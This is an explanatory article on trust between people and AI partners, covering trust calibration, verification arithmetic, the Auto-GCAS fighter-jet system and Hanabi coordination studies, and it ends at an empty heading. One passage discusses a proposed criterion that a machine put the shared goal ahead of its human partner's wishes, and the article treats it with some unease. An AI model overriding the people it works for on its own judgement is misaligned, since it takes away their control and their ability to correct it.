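# Trust between humans and AI systems that work as partners

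## What it means to trust a working partner

Researchers in psychology, engineering, computer science and philosophy study trust between people and artificial intelligence (AI). They ask when people depend on AI systems in their work, and when they have good reason to. Much of this research grew out of older work on trust between colleagues and trust in automation, meaning machines such as autopilots that select data, make decisions or control a process. AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal, can do a wider range of tasks than an autopilot. They can run commands on a computer, send messages or pass part of a job to another agent. Pilots, radiologists and programmers now work with AI or automation, as do blind people who want to know what is in a photograph. They all have to decide what to leave to the machine and what to check.

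How well people judge whether to trust an AI partner depends on more than the system itself. The system must be accessible, which in this field means that people, including disabled people, can both use it and check its output. People also need AI literacy, which is knowledge of what AI systems can and cannot do, and skill in using and judging them. Finally, there must be accountability, which means that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain a failure and bear its consequences.

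### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from organisational research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. In other words, trust is the willingness to depend on a partner whose failure would harm you. People can cooperate without it. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any foul play, so the employee risks very little and need not trust the colleague. Trust also differs from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and for that reason nobody wants to bring it.

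Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a partner that would justify depending on it, whether or not anyone does. Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of such qualities to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the partner wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity means that the partner keeps to principles that person finds acceptable.

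Their example is a junior employee looking for a mentor. Suppose one candidate knows the company thoroughly and is known for honesty, but has no particular attachment to the junior. The junior might not confess a mistake to this person, because an able and honest manager might well use the confession for the good of the company. Another candidate might be kind but not know who in the company should be told what, and could do real harm to the junior's career. So a lack of any one quality can undermine trust. Ability also varies by task, so the analyst whom everyone trusts with the figures may be the wrong person to call an important customer.

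Some people also trust more readily than others before they know anything about the partner. The evidence does not clearly show that these people are more careless. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review linking research on trust between people to research on machines, cites an experiment on people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, they caught 53.4% of its failures, while less complacent people caught 18.7%.

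Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a partner's work, whereas trust is a state of mind, and the two often don't match. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or doing so takes more effort than it saves. In *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that people under a heavy workload may accept a machine's suggestions more often without trusting it any more than before. They add that recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have cast doubt on how closely trust and reliance are related. An experimenter who counts how often people take an AI's advice is therefore measuring reliance, and needs a separate argument to draw conclusions about trust.

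The standard definitions differ slightly on whether trust is an attitude or a willingness. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues define it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to action. The difference matters mostly for measurement, because a person can think well of a system and still be unwilling to depend on it when enough is at stake.

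### What trust in a machine rests on

Lee and See began with accidents involving overtrust, which is depending on a partner more than its performance justifies. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe undertrust, or depending on a partner less than its performance justifies, in a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

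Calibrated trust matches how well the partner performs the task at hand, and it rises and falls with the evidence. Lee and See add two refinements that matter in practice. Trust has good resolution when a real change in the machine's capability produces a comparable change in trust, so a person trusts an excellent system much more than a poor one. Trust is specific when it applies to a particular function at a particular time. For example, a person with highly specific trust might trust a translation system for French, distrust it for Finnish, and trust it less for both when the source text is a bad scan, rather than just thinking the system is "pretty good".

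What should such trust go on? Lee and See name three bases.

Performance, meaning what the machine does and has done, includes ability, reliability and predictability, though it helps to keep them apart. Ability, or competence, is what a partner can do at its best on a given kind of task. Reliability is how consistently it performs the task correctly under working conditions. Predictability is how well the people who work with it can foresee its next action. A system that fails on every handwritten form is incompetent at them but quite predictable, and an office that knows this can send those forms to somebody else. A system that fails on one form in fifty, with no pattern, may be harder to work with.

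Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why somebody built it and whether people are using it as its designers intended. Suppose a firm uses an AI system to summarise contracts. Its last hundred summaries were accurate (performance), but it reads only the first thirty pages of any document (process), and its makers designed it for news articles (purpose). If a contract has its penalty clause on page forty, the system will miss it, and the firm could foresee this only by knowing the system's process or purpose.

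Lee and See match these bases to the qualities of a trustworthy person: performance to ability, process to integrity, and purpose to benevolence. They also report that trust tends to be fragile when it rests on a single basis, but can withstand occasional poor performance when it rests on several.

However, trust in a machine need not develop in the same order as trust in a person. Research on close relationships has found that people first base their trust on a partner's observed behaviour and develop faith late, if at all. In one study that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of an automated system's purpose started with a high level of faith in it and later based their trust on its dependability and predictability. Hearsay can also affect trust. People respond more slowly to warnings after a run of false alarms, but in another experiment, gossip that understated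 the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect. So a new user's trust may depend more on the maker's description or a colleague's enthusiasm than on anything the system has done.

### Why human partnership is the model

For most of its history, this research focused on what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person watches over a capable machine and steps in when it goes wrong. This works well for a factory line or a cruising airliner but poorly for an AI agent, because a person who watches every step of an agent's hour-long task also spends an hour on it and gains little by delegating.

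Organisations faced the same difficulty with people long ago. Mayer and colleagues observed that when firms let work teams direct themselves, managers could no longer watch everyone, so trust had to replace supervision. Good colleagues adjust how much they check each other's work. An accountant who knows that a colleague is excellent on tax but careless with dates checks only his dates, and he tells her when a file is outside his experience. After some months of correct dates she checks fewer of them, and after a bad week she checks more again. People who propose that AI systems should work as partners have this model in mind. Both parties have to do their part, since her selective checking works only because he is candid about his limits.

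Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, have tried to turn this into something engineers can design for. (This is Jessica R. Lee, not the John D. Lee of the 2004 review.) They argue that in work that constantly needs human judgement, it will not be enough to raise or calibrate people's trust in a machine by giving them more information about it. They treat the pair as the smallest unit worth studying and focus on its responsivity, meaning a partner's ability to foresee what the other will need and respond usefully as situations change, given the goals of the work. Trust then looks more like something the partners maintain by responding to each other than a level to be measured.

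They propose five criteria for a responsive machine. It should have the resources its task needs and report in good time if it lacks them. It should anticipate its human partner's needs and notice when the person has missed a signal. The division of tasks between them should be clear. The machine should keep track of its surroundings and of changes in its own capabilities. It should also put the shared goal first even when that conflicts with what its immediate partner wants, as when a commander's goals conflict with local ones. A fast, correct answer that interrupts someone at the wrong moment still counts as a failure of responsivity.

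The last criterion will make some readers uneasy, probably with good reason. A machine that can set aside its partner's wishes in favour of a shared goal needs to be right about what that goal is, and Chiou and Lee suggest only that it might, where appropriate, show how uncertain it is. The evidence for the five criteria is also at an early stage. Members of the project drew up 15 items from known problems and grouped them into the criteria. They then searched the literature, found 2,981 titles, and gave priority to the 315 most relevant. The studies supported each criterion, some of the finer points much better than others, but this is not a test of whether people's trust is better placed when machines are responsive. Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) have since presented work on such a test in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*.

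So far, the person has been the one who trusts and the machine the one that is trusted. Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024) stress in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* that in larger teams, an AI agent may also have to judge which of its human teammates it can depend on.

### When checking pays

The accountant's habit of checking dates but not tax has a simple logic, which a short formula captures. Verification means spending time, money or effort to check a partner's work before acting on it. Let p be the chance that a piece of work contains an error, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. On average a check saves p × d × L. It is worth making when

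p × d × L > c.

Suppose a task has a 2% chance of error, an error that goes uncaught loses 1,000 minutes, and a 10-minute check catches 80% of errors. The check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16 minutes, which is more than the 10 minutes it takes, so it is worth doing. If the chance of error falls to 1%, the check prevents an average loss of only 8 minutes and is no longer worth doing. The break-even error rate is 1.25%, where the check saves as much time as it takes.

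The formula assumes that a caught error takes no time to repair. If the repair takes 200 minutes, catching the error saves only 800, and the tipping point rises to about 1.6%. The formula also ignores what a person learns by checking, which can justify checking a new partner more often than the formula implies.

Its main use is to show why it helps for a partner to be candid about its limits. Imagine 100 tasks, with the same figures as before for checks and errors. Ten are hard, with a 10% chance of error each, and ninety are easy, with a 1% chance. If nothing distinguishes the hard tasks from the easy ones, the average error rate is 1.9% and checking everything is worthwhile. The checks take 1,000 minutes and save 1,520, a gain of 520. If the system flags the hard tasks, checking only those takes 100 minutes and saves 800, a gain of 700. The pair is 180 minutes better off, even though the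 system is no more accurate. Flagging tasks at random would give no such gain, so the partner needs a record of how reliably the flags pick out hard tasks.

Lee and See discuss accounts in which trust comes from an expected-value calculation that gradually improves with experience. They think these accounts are useful for working out how much trust would be right, but doubt that they describe how people come to trust, because experts seldom calculate and trust depends largely on feeling. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) raise the open question of whether the mental effort of calibrating trust might sometimes exceed the benefit in a fast-moving team.

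### What a clean record proves

The formula requires a value for p. Usually the only evidence for that value is the partner's record, and a clean record proves less than most people would guess.

Suppose a system has done n tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a run is (1 − f)ⁿ, so a long clean run is evidence against a high failure rate. Statisticians conventionally set the 95% upper bound on f at the rate that would give the run only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a bound of very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean tasks, the bound is about 1%, which does not establish that the system never fails. After 30 clean tasks, which may feel like a lot of experience with a new colleague, the bound is still about 10%. One failure in 300 tasks raises the bound from 1% to about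 1.6%.

In most offices, a "clean" check means only that nobody found anything wrong. If checks catch 80% of errors, then 300 checks that find nothing put the upper bound on the rate of detectable errors at 1%, and on the rate of all errors at 1.25%. That is the tipping point in the example above. In general, a cautious person keeps checking until the upper bound on the error rate, not just the best guess, falls below the point where checking is worthwhile. This takes about 3L/c clean checks, where L is the loss and c is the time per check. For a loss of 1,000 minutes and a check of 10 minutes, that makes 300 checks. For a loss of a million minutes it makes 300,000, more than any individual will ever do. Where failures are rare and terrible, performance alone cannot justify trust, and people have to rely on process (how the system works) and purpose (what its makers built it to do).

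The rule also assumes that the tasks are independent, the partner stays the same and conditions don't change, and these assumptions often fail in practice. Three hundred invoices from the same supplier are closer to one task done three hundred times, so they are little evidence of how the partner will handle the next supplier. An update to the model underneath an AI system may improve it, but strictly speaking the count starts again, and Tielman and colleagues note that in a team of people and AI at least one member is constantly changing. A record from quiet weeks does not carry over to a crisis, and a record on tax does not carry over to dates. A person with specific trust, in Lee and See's sense, will keep a separate count for each function. These counts grow slowly, since 300 clean tasks spread evenly over three functions support only "at most about 3%" for each.

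### The dispute over the model

The discussion so far has assumed that people can trust machines, which some philosophers deny. They argue that we can only rely on machines, because a machine has no goodwill towards anyone and cannot bear responsibility. If an alarm clock fails, its owner may be late and furious but has no grievance against the clock, as they would against a friend who promised to call and did not bother. On this view, trust is the attitude that makes such a grievance possible. The psychologists' definition gives some support to this view, since Mayer and colleagues restrict trust to parties that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition.

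Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions, but they argue that it carries the intentions of its designers, so the question of benevolence can be answered by looking to those people. I may reasonably ask whether the firm behind my navigation system wants me to arrive or wants me to drive past its advertisers. A philosopher can object that what I trust is then the firm. That may be right, but it would be odd to conclude that a person can only rely on the machine.

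In an experiment described in Lee and See's review, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan asked participants to run a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant in which they could hand over control of a pump. Some participants knew that an automatic controller would take over, while others believed that another operator would, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust predicted delegation more strongly among those who knew it was a machine. Among those who believed it was a person, delegation also depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared. The experimenters suggest that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel that they keep all of it with a machine. If that is right, the philosophers have identified a real difference, and it matters for deciding who is responsible when a machine fails. People can still be willing to depend on a machine at some risk,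 which is all that trust in the plainer sense requires.

Researchers also disagree about whether to call AI a "teammate". Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, insists that AI is a tool and calls the contrary view erroneous but increasingly dominant. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, agree that AI lacks consciousness and human-like intentions, but think we must reconsider what a team member is because AI influences decisions and shared results. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of agents already in use in organisations, criticises both labels. It argues that "tool" implies an organisation need not rethink anything, and that "teammate" presumes a symmetry between person and agent that does not exist.

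Ten researchers addressed this disagreement at BritCHI 2026, a conference held in London in November. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the research centre where two of them work, reports that they separate what a system does, how people experience it, and what role and responsibilities it should have. An AI assistant might do a colleague's tasks, and feel like one to the people it works with, without being able to take on a colleague's legal or ethical duties. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement, since Margaryan can be right about duties while Richter and Schwabe are right about function.

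The three questions are distinct, but they overlap in practice. RC Trust notes in its summary that a system which communicates naturally and volunteers suggestions may lead people to treat it as a social partner, whatever the organisation calls it. A manager can call the system a "tool" in the policy and still find that staff have stopped checking its work. The distinction is conceptual and comes with no new experiments, so it leaves open what an organisation should do when employees' habits conflict with its policy.

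Benk and Sokol (2026) make a more radical complaint in their October paper, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. By "bidirectional alignment" they mean, roughly, that people and AI systems adjust to each other's view of a problem. They imagine a hiker at a fork in fog, with a storm coming. An AI system correctly tells the hiker that the left path is shorter and recommends it. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust was well calibrated on the question of which path was shorter, but that was the wrong question, and nothing in the exchange would have revealed this. Perhaps the hiker should have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

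Benk and Sokol argue that calibration belongs in what decision theorists call small worlds, where the options and possible outcomes are known. There it makes sense to compare a person's trust with the system's actual accuracy. In large worlds, the goals may be unclear, nobody can say what the correct answer was, and the system may change what the user wants. They would have AI help people choose a strategy and work out what the decision is about, instead of giving them an answer to accept or reject. Their claim is narrower than their title. They object that researchers apply calibration outside its proper range without examining whether its assumptions still hold, but they do not say that trust is irrelevant. The checking formula is a small-world rule because it requires a value for L, which the hiker did not have.

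Even so, a system that helps the hiker think through the whole decision will make smaller claims along the way, such as that the left path has no shelter or that the storm will arrive by four. Each of these claims is true or false and takes some effort to check. And if an AI system can shift a person's goals during a conversation, as Benk and Sokol themselves argue, the person has more reason to ask whose interests the system serves. Mayer and colleagues treated this as a question of benevolence, and it remains however much the person and the system deliberate together.

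## Fighter pilots and the system that takes over to prevent a crash

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is software that takes control of a fighter jet when a crash is imminent and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. It is automation of the older kind, since engineers wrote its rules and it does not learn as it flies. Relying on it is still demanding, because pilots must let a machine overrule them close to the ground. Unlike Benk and Sokol's hiker, who was asking the wrong question, a pilot in a dive knows that the question is whether the aircraft will clear the ground, and the answer comes within seconds. Even so, the US Air Force and its partners needed about thirty years to develop a system that could act on the answer and that pilots would accept.

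### Why warnings failed

Auto-GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have blacked out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, an Air Force Research Laboratory article, Weber (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Amy Burns, who managed the laboratory's collision-avoidance programme, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had six different warning systems before Auto-GCAS, and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to an alarm, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. The alarms also often sounded too early, which is a common cause of undertrust. Pilots who knew exactly where the ground was grew tired of the warnings and ignored them or switched them off, so they lost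 the benefit of the true alarms too.

Better engineering could not have cured the false alarms. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) traced the system's history and found that the reason was arithmetic. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Pilots regarded a recovery as a nuisance if it began more than about 1.5 seconds before the last point at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. The engineers called this interval the nuisance budget.

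Earlier work had shown that an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. A useful warning therefore has to sound at least 2 seconds before the last point at which the pilot can recover, while an attentive pilot is still content to carry on. Suppose pilots make 1,000 dives that come this close to the ground, and in one of them the pilot has lost track of the ground. The alarm is a nuisance in the other 999. A later alarm would avoid those nuisances, but the one pilot who needed it would no longer have time to react.

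### How the system uses the last second and a half

A computer needs almost no time to react, so it can wait until after an attentive pilot would have pulled up. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the navigation sensors place the aircraft on this map, and the software projects the aircraft's path and builds a profile of the highest ground ahead. It also continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency pull-up. The software does nothing until this escape path is about to touch the profile. The system then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight, before returning control. The pilot can override it at any point.

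Burns said her team designed the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014) put the trigger at 1.5 seconds in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. By either figure, the system acts no earlier than an attentive pilot would.

The earlier systems had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide to danger. A level pass at 500 feet can be safe, while a fast, near-vertical dive may be unrecoverable at 3,000 feet. Measuring the time left to avoid a crash avoids this problem but leaves little room for error. The map, the aircraft's estimated position and the model of how it will respond are all slightly wrong, so the software has to act early enough to allow for these errors. Niedober and colleagues explain that the engineers had to fit these allowances within the same 1.5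 seconds. If a poor map had required a margin of 3 seconds, they would have had to choose between a system that annoyed pilots by acting too early and one that could act too late to prevent a crash.

The designers had decided in advance how to make that kind of choice by ranking three principles: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last can prevent more crashes, because pilots can turn off a system that irritates them. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of crashes when it is on, but irritates pilots so much that they leave it on for only half their flights, while another would prevent 90% and pilots always leave it on. If a crash is equally likely on every flight, the first version prevents 49% of crashes and the second 90%.

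### How pilots came to trust it

*Distrust of Automation* (2021), published by ASASI, a society of air safety investigators, includes US military slides that describe "fierce resistance from the pilot community" to the idea. Some of the opposition had little to do with the technology. Koltai and colleagues came across some funding officials who believed that good pilots don't crash and so would not need such a system. One version of this belief was that these accidents weed out the weak.

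For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) gave 15 test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base in California an online survey, then interviewed them for 20 to 60 minutes. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, and secondly because they had seen in testing that it was reliable. They also liked the recovery manoeuvre, because rolling level and pulling 5 g is what they are trained to do. Familiarity probably matters more here than in most automation, because a pilot has no time to ask why the aircraft has started to move, and an unfamiliar manoeuvre, even a slightly better one, could easily feel like a fault.

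In Koltai and colleagues' account, most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers behind the system, and pilots said this had raised their trust in Auto-GCAS before they flew with it. They were also more willing to believe a fellow pilot who presented a new technology than a manager or an engineer. Rumours reduced trust. One story held that the system had failed to prevent a crash, but the aircraft did not have it installed.

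Both the test pilots and the engineers described their attitude as healthy scepticism, meaning that they withheld trust until they had evidence. Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to plot their trust against the system's capability, both at first and after experience with it. The 11 who did so tended to start well below the line where trust matches capability and to finish just under it. The graph shows that these pilots thought their trust had become calibrated, but because they supplied both numbers, it would look the same if they had misjudged what the system could do. They had also helped to test Auto-GCAS, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them view it more favourably than other pilots would.

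Operational pilots are therefore a better test. *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019) analyzed an online survey of 142 F-16 pilots, conducted after the system entered service on the aircraft in 2014. Only about 12% had experienced an activation, so most had formed their opinion of the system without seeing it do its main job. The analysis found a strong relationship between how useful pilots thought the system was and how much they used it. How easy they found it to use had a weaker, indirect connection. The survey cannot show that thinking the system useful makes pilots use it. Still, the result gives some weight to a worry from the earlier interviews, in which a number of test pilots said that Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they were too competent to need it. Pilots who think this way might approve of the system but see no need to leave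 it on.

The Air Force also sent researchers to the squadrons. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans for a four-year field study, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year of interviews. Pilots generally received the system well and, in the researchers' judgement, trusted it appropriately. Ordinary pilots showed the same healthy scepticism as test pilots had, and reports of lives saved helped to build trust. To the researchers' surprise, pilots said activations had not damaged the system's reputation.

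Pilots also tended to blame the system's faults on hardware, which helped preserve their trust in it. This may be reasonable engineering, since a broken sensor on one jet is little evidence about the software on the others. But sound software doesn't make the pilot of the jet with the broken sensor any safer. If pilots blamed hardware by habit, without finding out what had gone wrong, evidence of faults would no longer affect their trust.

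### Saves, and what they can prove

Few pilots ever experience an activation, so much of their trust in the system has to come from stories about those who have. In the best-known case, a foreign trainee flying with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre. Auto-GCAS rolled the jet upright and began to climb, and the trainee woke in time to help pull up. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reported that the Air Force declassified the cockpit video, and that the trainee and his instructor went to Edwards to meet the people who had developed the system. The video lets anyone watch the system save a particular pilot. Few safety measures can offer this kind of evidence, because nobody can name the people saved by, for example, a vaccine or a seat-belt law.

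The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The manufacturer's count is slightly higher, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave those figures in an announcement that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, quoted by the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il on 2 December 2026 in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*. Neither count includes another fighter, the F-22. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports three F-22s saved, though Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* treats only one of those saves as completely confirmed.

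The system has saved lives, but the number of saves is small as statistical evidence of reliability. A count of saves also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Even if it had faced 12 emergencies and never failed, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 22% under the rule for clean records. The laboratory's claim that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes therefore has to rest on other evidence, and Niedober and colleagues say that the engineers based their own trust on tests.

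Pilots can much more easily check that the system won't interfere unnecessarily than that it will prevent a crash. Every flight without an unwanted pull-up adds evidence, and a squadron soon has hundreds of such flights. The designers' decision to put non-interference ahead of preventing crashes therefore had a second advantage, perhaps unintended, because pilots could verify non-interference in ordinary work.

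### When pilots trust it too much

A system that reliably prevents crashes may lead pilots to take more risks. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one said he had felt more comfortable flying lower with it. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly exactly as they had before, but fighter pilots look for an advantage in any equipment and might come to use Auto-GCAS as a combat tool, though it was meant as a last resort.

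The display makes this harder to resolve. As a collision approaches, two arrowheads called chevrons move in from the sides of the pilot's head-up display and meet when the system is about to act. Lyons and colleagues found that the chevrons helped test pilots anticipate the system and so trust it. The chevrons also show precisely how much closer to the ground a pilot can go. Pilots who tested the system during development generally wanted them off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. The field interviews did not settle the question, since Ho and colleagues also found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly. Koltai and colleagues had proposed a simulator experiment to compare the altitudes pilots chose with and without chevrons, which seems the right way to find out.

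### How far the case carries over

Auto-GCAS had almost every advantage a system could have in gaining people's trust. It does one job with one manoeuvre, which stays the same from flight to flight. Its successes are obvious to everyone. Engineers worked on it for decades, and the final development programme alone included 103 test flights. A general-purpose AI system that changes every few months and that people use for tasks its makers never tried has none of these advantages.

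Even within military aviation, trust in Auto-GCAS does not automatically transfer to other machines. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traced the April crash of an uncrewed combat aircraft to a fault in a newly designed autopilot. Pilots seem to recognise that such aircraft differ from Auto-GCAS. Researchers described a future "autonomous wingman", an uncrewed jet under a pilot's command, to 166 F-16 and F-22 pilots, whose worries included extra workload, poor reliability and the lack of a human decision-maker. Some also raised accountability, which hardly came up in the earlier interviews about Auto-GCAS.

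The method of the nuisance tests may transfer to other AI systems more easily than the pilots' trust. The engineers measured when pilots would have acted themselves and designed the system not to intervene before then. The makers of an AI system that reviews contracts could similarly record which problems experienced lawyers would stop to query and have the system interrupt only for those. But deciding when to interrupt would be harder, because software can calculate the last safe moment to pull out of a dive, while a bad clause may cause harm at signing, years later, or never.

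Pilot and machine also swap roles once software does the flying. Auto-GCAS monitors the pilot's flying and pulls the jet up only at the last second, and the pilot can forget about it for a whole career. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) deals with crewed fighters in which an autonomous system would manoeuvre the jet while the pilot handled other combat tasks. The pilot would have to monitor that system, which would take attention away from those tasks. Pilots do not have to divide their attention this way with Auto-GCAS, so their trust in it gives little indication of how well they would do so.

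## A card game in which people disliked a capable AI partner

Auto-GCAS performs one manoeuvre, which pilots already knew from their training. Most partners do many things, and their colleagues have to guess why. Researchers study that guessing with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

### One hint, two readings

In the two-player game, each player holds five cards from a deck of 50. The cards come in five colours and run from 1 to 5, with three copies of each 1, two of each 2, 3 and 4, and one of each 5. The players try to build one pile per colour in ascending order, and they score a point for each card they place, up to 25. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Players may say nothing else about the cards. Discarding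 a card returns one token. The team loses a life when someone plays a card that doesn't fit its pile, and the game ends when the team loses its third life.

Suppose the red pile has only a 1 on it, and your partner points to one of your cards and says it is red. You can see no other red cards, so nine are unaccounted for: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 can be played next, so if you take the hint literally, the card has a 2 in 9 chance, about 22%, of being playable.

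But your partner can see the card and chose to spend a token on a hint about it. It may be a 2 that your partner wants you to play, or it may be the 5, which your partner is warning you not to discard because there is no other. If you play it and it is the 5, the team loses a life and can never finish the red pile. If you hold on to it and it is a 2, the team has wasted a token and a turn.

Experienced players settle such questions by convention, such as agreeing to hint only at cards that the partner will eventually play. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people read into hints beyond their literal content. Using 425 games from a public Hanabi site, they calculated how likely each played card was to fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. The average chance of failure was 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the plays failed. On the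 same turns, the card that looked safest from that information would have failed 15.6% of the time, so players did better by interpreting their partner's hints than they would have by relying on the literal content. The site's community publishes its conventions, and casual players would probably show a smaller gap between expected and actual failures.

### Why practice with a copy produces a private code

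Some Hanabi programs follow rules that a programmer wrote. Others use reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays a huge number of games and learns to favour the moves that earn points. The agent often trains with a copy of itself, which researchers call self-play. Self-play produced superhuman chess and Go programs, but its drawback in a cooperative game is that the copy shares every habit the agent picks up.

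Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use a much smaller game that shows the problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a lamp on or leave it off, at no cost. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can instead pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which leaves the pair with 5. (Either player can also quit for a point or less.)

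Two copies that practise together can settle on "lamp on means cat" or "lamp on means dog", and either code works perfectly. If agents from separate training runs then meet, and each run picked its code by chance, half the pairs will have opposite codes. The average score is zero, which is worse than removing the wall. If q is the chance that Bob uses Alice's code, the lamp earns on average

10q − 10(1 − q),

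which is more than 5 only when q is above 0.75. So Alice should use the lamp only if she is more than 75% sure how Bob will read it.

Hanabi allows many more such codes. Two copies of an agent might learn that a green hint means "play your oldest card", which no outsider would guess. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) includes previously published results for a self-play agent that averaged 24.0 with a copy of itself and 3.0 with agents it had not trained with.

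In 2020, Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play, a training method that uses a game's symmetries to prevent this. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so the training can shuffle them for one partner and not the other. If one agent's green is the other's blue, a code that depends on green stops earning points, and the agents learn only conventions that work for any colour. In the lamp game, the same method would make both codes useless, so removing the wall would be the best choice. Other-Play agents averaged 22.5 points with unfamiliar agents, nearly as many as the 24.1 they scored with copies of themselves.

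In a small early test with people, Other-Play averaged 15.8, better than the 9.2 of a comparable self-play agent but well below 22.5. The method assumes that the partner has also trained in this way to play with strangers, and people have not. It also fails to remove some private codes. Siu and colleagues mention Other-Play agents that use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". Shuffling the colours can't remove this code because it works with any colour.

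### What players made of Other-Play

Siu and colleagues expected people to prefer Other-Play and to score better with it than with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules that follows common human conventions. Each of the 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. Participants did not know which agent they were playing with, and the researchers varied which came first.

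The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). If the agents were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 71% of the time. A study of 29 people could miss a modest difference, but nothing suggests that Other-Play did worse. But participants preferred SmartBot on every favourable question. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and thought it was a more reliable partner and a better player.

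Participants were divided only on which agent took more mental effort. Their comments suggest that some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reported in its account of the study that one participant got a headache from the stress. Another thought SmartBot was dumb but workable, while Other-Play seemed to know the rules but not how to play as a team.

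The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, so they can't use much of what they know when a partner plays strangely. They also point out that experience correlated significantly with higher scores with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. The two correlations (0.25 and 0.19) are too close together to show a real difference, so they support the explanation only weakly. The ratings are better evidence, and they matter outside the game because the first people to use an AI system at work are often experts.

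### Which traits predict a good rating

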